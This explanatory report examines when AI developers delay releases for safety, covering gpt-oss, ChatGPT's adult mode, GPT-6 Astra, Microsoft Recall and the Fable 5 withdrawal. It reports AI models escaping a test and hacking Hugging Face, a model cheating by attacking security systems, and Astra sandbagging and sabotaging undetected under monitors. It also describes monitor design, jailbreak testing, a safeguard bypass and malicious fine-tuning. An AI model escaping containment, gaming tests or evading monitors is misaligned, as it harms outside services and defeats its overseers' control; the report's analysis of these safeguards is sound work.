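# When an AI Developer Should Break a Public Release Commitment for Safety Reasons

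## What is a release commitment, and how can it conflict with a safety commitment?

A release commitment is an AI developer's public statement that a model or feature will be available by a date, within a period or in a stated form. A large developer has probably also made a safety commitment, which is a public statement that it will not train or release a model unless the model meets stated safety conditions. If the developer has announced that a model will launch next week, and its testers then find that the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help, it may be unable to keep both commitments.

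Software companies have long announced products before finishing them, and have often released them late. AI developers have the added difficulty that they cannot tell what a model can do from its design, so they have to test it, sometimes shortly before launch. Those tests can produce new risk information, meaning evidence of danger that the developer did not have when it promised the release. Whether that evidence justifies breaking the promise depends partly on what the developer promised and how firmly.

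### How firmly a release commitment binds

The weakest release commitment is a vague intention, with no date after which it is clearly broken. In spring 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would publish a language model for download "in the coming months", as Singh reported in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Altman added that the company still had some decisions to make.

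A target period is firmer. By June 2025 Altman was telling people to expect the same model later that summer, so an October release would have been late. A fixed date is firmer still, because even a one-day delay is visible. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall, a Windows feature that stores regular screenshots so that users can search them, would arrive with a new line of laptops on 18 June.

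An advertised feature of a product already on sale is a stronger commitment still. In autumn 2024, Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with a more capable version of its assistant Siri that it had not yet shipped, and some buyers paid for the phone partly because of it. A contract with a customer is the strongest commitment. In June 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a $200 million agreement to develop prototype AI systems, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. A customer with a signed agreement has remedies that a reader of a social media post lacks, although an "estimated" date gives the supplier some leeway.

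This ranking combines how precise a commitment is with how much people rely on it, and the two don't always go together. A chief executive who posts an exact launch day for a free model makes a very precise commitment to people who have paid nothing, while Apple was much vaguer about when the new Siri would come, even to people who had bought the phone.

### Five ways of breaking one

A developer can postpone a release without cancelling it, as OpenAI did more than once with its downloadable model in 2025. It can also release on time but restrict who gets access. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

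Shipping a weaker version lets a developer keep the promised date and audience, but people get less than they expected. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no evident link to cybersecurity. Whether restricting access or weakening the model breaks a promise depends on the wording. A developer could limit a release considerably and still keep the promise "We will release the model," but not the promise "Every subscriber will get the full model."

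A developer that cancels a release gives up the product, but a cancellation can be hard to tell from a long postponement while it is happening. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would no longer ship its o3 model separately, then reversed the decision in April. OpenAI had cancelled the separate release to simplify its product range, not because of any danger.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model after launch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later after a US government directive, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. By then, customers may have built the model into their work. Anyone who meant harm has also had some days to use it, and withdrawal limits only future harm.

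### What a safety framework requires

Developers set out their safety commitments in published safety frameworks, which list capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI issued its first framework in December 2023 and the second version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

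Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

| Level | What the model can do | Before deployment | During development |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Security controls around the model, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
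| Critical | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits, at every severity level, across many hardened critical systems with no human involved; or devises and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

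The procedure starts with automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask human experts to study it in more depth. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm, and the remaining risk. The committee then recommends deployment, more testing, or different release conditions.

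The advisory committee only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person may therefore announce a launch and decide whether the model is safe enough to launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and only the board can reverse the decision.

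OpenAI has applied the thresholds cautiously in that it does not wait for proof. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first to reach High in cybersecurity, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

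The weak point is the standard for safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguard sections give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism has force because "sufficiently minimize" sets no numerical threshold, and the company that wants to ship decides when it has done enough. The Critical level is looser still, because in 2025 OpenAI left its safeguards unspecified and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI did not announce a broader approach until 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra warning, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. Meanwhile, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest under tighter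 controls, and released the model on 3 September. A halt that lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards can be short if the company writes the specification during the halt.

### When a developer cannot keep both

Suppose a developer has promised to release a model in two weeks and learns today that the model has crossed a threshold above which its safety commitment requires more safeguards. If the safeguards take one week to build and test, there is no conflict. If they take six, the developer must miss the date, release something other than what it announced, or break its safety commitment. The conflict arises whenever safeguards need more time than remains before the release date, so precise promises and late testing both make it more likely. A developer that had promised a release only "in the coming months" could spend six weeks on safeguards without anyone noticing a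 delay.

Sometimes extra time does not help, because the promised form of release is itself dangerous. For example, a developer may have promised a model to everyone but have no way to make it safe enough for anyone beyond vetted companies.

The *Preparedness Framework* contains an exception for competition, but none for a release date that OpenAI has already announced. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the rival's release, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. This is an escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which a developer may set a commitment aside. Launch announcements rarely include one for safety, though adding it would take only a few words.

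### What the law adds

For large developers, two American state laws turn part of the safety commitment into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with its own framework for catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, which is lower than OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm". Only the state Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

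That maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers. The legislature had cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and had exempted misleading safety statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty to comply with a published framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue.

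Both laws require a company to follow safety rules that it wrote itself and can rewrite, and neither specifies how safe a model must be. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer facing a launch date could therefore loosen its framework, release the model, and explain the change afterwards, though having to explain it publicly is some deterrent.

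Whether the law requires a developer to keep a safety promise can also depend on which document contains it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that California law requires. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It repeats the Critical cybersecurity threshold almost word for word as "Tier 3" but omits the instruction to halt development. That instruction remains in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as covering practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The legal duty to comply applies to the milder *Frontier Governance Framework*, though California could still pursue a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company made it.

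Even a duty to comply is hard to enforce when the wording is loose. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the safeguards apply only to models that are rated High in cybersecurity and can also act alone over long periods.

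No comparable statute obliges a developer to meet a launch date. A date usually binds only through contract, advertising law, or securities law if investors relied on it. Florida's suit against OpenAI shows the kind of advertising statute involved, although it concerns the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, not launch dates. In most cases, then, the law favors keeping the safety commitment. Federal contracts are an exception. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a promise to deliver a model to a federal agency could in principle override the developer's duty under California law to follow a safety framework.

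### Why open weights are different

Most commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download, and cannot take them back afterward.

Many of the safeguards OpenAI lists work only while it hosts the model. They include monitoring requests, blocking dangerous answers, banning accounts, checking identities and patching newly found ways around a model's refusals. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that stops unauthorised actions while the model is working, and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. A copy on someone else's machine keeps only the protections built into the model, such as training it to refuse or removing dangerous material from its training data, and the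 new owner can weaken the refusals by training the model further.

For this reason, OpenAI treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a significant change that can require a new assessment. When the company plans to release weights, its testers are meant to try such further training. The same model could therefore pass the assessment as a hosted service but fail it as a download. A developer that had promised open weights could offer hosted access instead, but that would break its promise about the form of the release.

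Withdrawal after launch is the only one of the five ways of breaking a release commitment that is impossible with open weights. A developer that launches a hosted model too early can restrict it or switch it off the next day, although this doesn't undo any harm that has already happened. A developer releasing open weights has to act on any doubt before publication.

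## What have developers done when a risk appeared before a release?

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a downloadable model a few days before launch to run more safety tests. It also shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026 and slowed Astra in August 2026. The cases differ in how firmly OpenAI had committed itself and how much it knew about the danger when it changed its plans.

### The open-weight model OpenAI postponed twice

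Sam Altman announced an open-weight OpenAI model on 31 March 2025. ActuIA reported that OpenAI intended to publish it within the year, and that it would be the company's first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI then aimed to release it in June.

The first delay was unrelated to safety. In June Altman said the model would take a little longer because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. ActuIA described the cause as a technical breakthrough that needed more time.

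Around 12 July Altman announced another delay, this time for safety. He wrote on X that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He gave no new date and said OpenAI did not know how long the work would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* also quotes his reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as writing that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later.

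Judging by Altman's and Clark's statements, OpenAI delayed because it did not yet know enough. Neither said that a test had gone badly, which would have been a stronger reason to delay. But because the model's weights were to be open, not knowing enough was still a good reason to wait.

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes. That was about three weeks after the launch Altman had called off. The July delay hardly broke a promise, because the mid-July launch had appeared only in press reports until Altman confirmed it by cancelling it, and early August still met his public target of later that summer.

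### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Alongside the model, OpenAI published a study of how dangerous someone could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal counts don't measure how much harm an attacker could do with the model, because the attacker can train the refusals away. They therefore trained the finished model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible of causing harm. They called this method malicious fine-tuning.

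The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, using OpenAI's own training methods. They imagined an attacker who knew machine learning well, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

They began by removing the refusals. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it separately in two dangerous fields:

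- **Biology.** The model practised answering biology questions with a web browser, using a mix of public and internal data. Early experiments showed that it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers created extra practice material for that skill.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles that ask the player to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had a command line, standard security-testing tools and a browser.

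The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. They also compared them with those of three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the extra training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

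The training barely helped in cybersecurity. Neither the model nor o3 completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints from the researchers. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which hacking practice did little to fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, without advancing them much. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the model card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had also reviewed the tests.

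In the study, the researchers acknowledge that the protections inside the model achieved little. They could remove its refusals almost completely. OpenAI had also cut some biology-related training data by about half, but gpt-oss did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut. The case for release therefore rested almost entirely on the model being too weak to do severe harm, even in the hands of a capable attacker.

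That makes the comparison with o3 important, and o3 was not far below the High threshold in biology. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made several recommendations about that test. In response, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version, because an earlier version had overstated their performance.

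METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR had marked six as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not show them to METR. Outsiders could therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they could not check what score would have stopped the release.

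The study could have underestimated or overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. The researchers had fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than the study shows, which would make the added risk smaller. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each developer releases something just slightly more capable than the last open model, open models could gradually pass the High threshold without any single release looking dangerous.

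It is unclear how much of this work OpenAI did during the three-week delay. The comparisons include Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, so at least some of the testing happened around then or later. OpenAI eventually released the model in the form it had promised.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adults like adults. He also said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

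At a briefing in December, an OpenAI executive moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again without setting a new date. On 25 March, about five months after Altman's promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. ChatGPT still restricted erotic content in September 2026, and OpenAI had set no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

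One obstacle was telling adults from children. OpenAI planned to rely mainly on software that estimates a user's age, which it began introducing in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the system at one point classified about 12% of underage users as adults. If that rate held for the roughly 100 million people under 18 who used ChatGPT each week, the system would have given about 12 million minors access to erotic chats.

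The Next Web gives the error rate as about 10% and describes it as the share of all users whom the system might misclassify. The share of minors the system treats as adults is a different figure and the more useful one here, because a system could wrongly block many adults and still protect children well. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. That is true, but at ChatGPT's size even a 1% error rate would expose a million minors a week.

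OpenAI's advisers raised a second problem, emotional dependence, which better age checks would not solve because adults could become dependent too. In January 2026 the company briefed the council of outside experts it had chosen to advise it on wellbeing and AI, and the members unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected minors to get around the protections, and they also argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent in unhealthy ways. One member cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

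The third difficulty was that engineers found it harder than expected to make the models reliably produce sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When they trained the models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web. Some investors also doubted that a feature with little commercial upside was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. The company was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

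OpenAI's stated reasons changed as these problems accumulated. In early March a spokesperson said the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* reported that OpenAI also told Axios that "Getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. This was close to what the advisers had said in January. Someone who read only the "higher priority" statement would have seen no sign of a safety problem and taken the delay for an ordinary change of plans.

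OpenAI could have given a simpler explanation. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, and a system that let through 12% of minors did not meet that condition. The company could have published the error rate, set a target rate and postponed the feature until the system reached it. Nothing obliged OpenAI to do this, and its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for erotic chat or emotional dependence.

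It is also doubtful that much of this was new risk information. OpenAI had to build and test the system to measure its error rate, but it was already obvious in October that some minors might get through and that some adults might become too attached. The Next Web criticises the company for announcing the feature before solving these problems, but gives it some credit for shelving it. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI could have avoided much of the reversal by consulting its advisers before Altman named a release month.

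### Astra's delay in summer 2026

The events that slowed Astra began with an accident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

Immediately after the July accident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. In response to the accident, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks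 and receives rewards for good results. This pause was separate from the steps OpenAI took after it found that Astra itself might be dangerous.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended automated monitoring to every use in which Astra could act on its own. It also said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, whereas Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 in June because of a government directive.

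OpenAI delayed Astra without missing a public launch date, because it had not set one. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the timing of the release as "unclear". Even on 1 September, two days before launch, OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company had said publicly that it was slowing down, but outsiders could not compare the eventual launch with an earlier plan. They can measure only the 27 days between the warning and the release.

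On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause and the new safeguards. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. The company restarted that run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. Because the run was meant for future versions of Astra, stopping it did not necessarily delay the version that OpenAI released in September.

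OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring system first scans the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated checkers, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

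OpenAI said the changes to its research systems had involved "great cost" and delays, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the new safeguards and the lost research time.

### The evidence that Astra was dangerous

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measured how far the model could turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory.

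OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and common tools. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which it did in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in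 a well-protected operating system and use one to gain greater control over the computer.

Irregular, an outside security company, reached a somewhat more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

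OpenAI applied the Critical rating even though the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the published evidence does not clearly establish "many". Astra had broken into the browser and operating system so quickly that waiting for it to succeed against more targets would have been hard to justify.

### What OpenAI changed before releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody requested. To reduce the first risk, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the set by attacking its earlier models.

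OpenAI also searched automatically for new jailbreaks. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI. The company found more prompts that made Astra help develop attacks, and added protections against them. Four outside firms with special access then looked for jailbreaks that would get past the safeguards while leaving Astra's hacking ability intact. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, although one may still exist.

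For the second danger, OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face accident. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card to stress that an absence of failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

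The monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this reasoning had become less revealing. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

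OpenAI responded that these failures occurred mainly when testers had instructed Astra to hide, and that in other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring only as far as Astra behaves the same way outside tests. If it did not, the next safeguard would be the monitor, which OpenAI had just found to be weaker than before. The public version of the monitor also runs alongside Astra instead of approving each action in advance, so some harm could occur before it intervenes.

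OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Safety was only one reason for the stages. Astra was also a very large model, and OpenAI needed time to add computing capacity, a spokesperson said in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

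The restrictions on hacking were substantial. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack demonstrating that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for approved defenders. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the standard safeguards keep a useful tool from them as well as from criminals. OpenAI planned to expand Daybreak Blue after the initial period with a small group of testers.

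### An earlier case from Microsoft

Microsoft faced a similar decision in 2024 over Recall, its screenshot feature for Windows. After the announcement in May, security researchers examined early copies and found that Recall stored text from users' screenshots in a database that malicious software on the same computer could read. On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and would add encryption and identity checks. Less than a week later it cancelled the June launch, and the laptops meant to include Recall went on sale without it. Microsoft gave volunteer testers a revised version in November and began releasing it more widely in April 2025, about ten months late. Announcing Recall early helped expose the risk because outsiders had several weeks to examine it before it reached ordinary users.

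### How the cases compare

| | gpt-oss | Adult mode | Astra | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Open weights "in the coming months", later "this summer" | Erotica for verified adults in December 2025 | A future release, with no date | On new laptops from 18 June 2024 |
| What prompted the safety delay | A need for more evidence about high-risk areas | Minors passing as adults, fears of emotional dependence, and illegal content, alongside commercial doubts | Signs of Critical hacking ability, later confirmed | Screenshot data that attackers could read |
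| What the developer did | Ran more safety tests | Postponed twice, then shelved the feature to study its effects | Tightened security, added monitoring and strengthened refusals | Added encryption and identity checks, and made the feature optional |
| Length of delay | About three weeks from the planned July launch | Still no launch date in September 2026 | 27 days from warning to release; original plan unknown | About ten months |
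| What shipped | Both models, with open weights as promised | No adult mode | The model, with restricted hacking abilities | A revised feature |

These cases are weak evidence of how often developers delay for safety, because they include only delays that became public. A developer that hasn't announced a date can delay without telling anyone. OpenAI mentioned at a security conference on 5 August that it was slowing some research, but did not disclose the two-week training pause until 18 August, and it could have kept both private.

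Public databases do not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on press articles. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) appears in the monitor because OpenAI made the delay public. The entry also describes Astra's development as paused, when OpenAI had paused only parts of it.

Developers that notice a risk and release on schedule may leave no public record either, unless someone later suffers harm or an employee speaks out. Unreported delays make developers look less cautious than they are, while unreported decisions to release despite a risk make them look more cautious. Nobody outside the companies knows which is more common. Three of these four cases come from OpenAI, which may reflect how much the company announces and how closely journalists follow it as much as how often it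 delays.

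## What happens when a government asks for the delay?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two AI releases within a fortnight. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies. OpenAI had decided for itself how much risk was acceptable with gpt-oss and Astra, but in June officials made that judgement and the developers had to decide whether to comply.

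### How Anthropic came to withdraw Fable 5

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work, as it had with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. It offered Fable 5 to the public and relied on safeguards to stop people from using the model's hacking abilities. The most important safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

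The government knew about the launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with US officials, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and private organisations to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cited a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the 9 June date several times and heard no objection.

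Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials on a call about another subject, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

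The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that other officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks. A source on the company's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

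In both accounts, officials asked before they ordered, and Anthropic argued instead of complying. The accounts differ on how much warning and explanation the company received. If the deadline was 90 minutes, the offer to let Anthropic fix the problem was worth little, because the company eventually fixed it by training a new classifier.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, although the government had not formally banned Americans from using them.

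### Whether the finding justified a withdrawal

Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and exposed nothing new. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also write the same demonstration of an attack.

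Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but they did not publish their evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. That would have been a much stronger reason to act quickly, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

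A better argument for the officials' position does not depend on what the Amazon researchers extracted. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public, and only the safeguards made Fable 5 different. A gap in those safeguards was therefore more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only routine security work.

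The comparison with weaker models makes that answer convincing for the requests in Amazon's report. It gives less evidence about whether a variation on the technique could have unlocked something worse. Officials had about a day to investigate that possibility.

Later judgements mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, examined the safeguards used before and after the fix. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and CAISI's view comes from Anthropic's account, so neither is fully independent confirmation.

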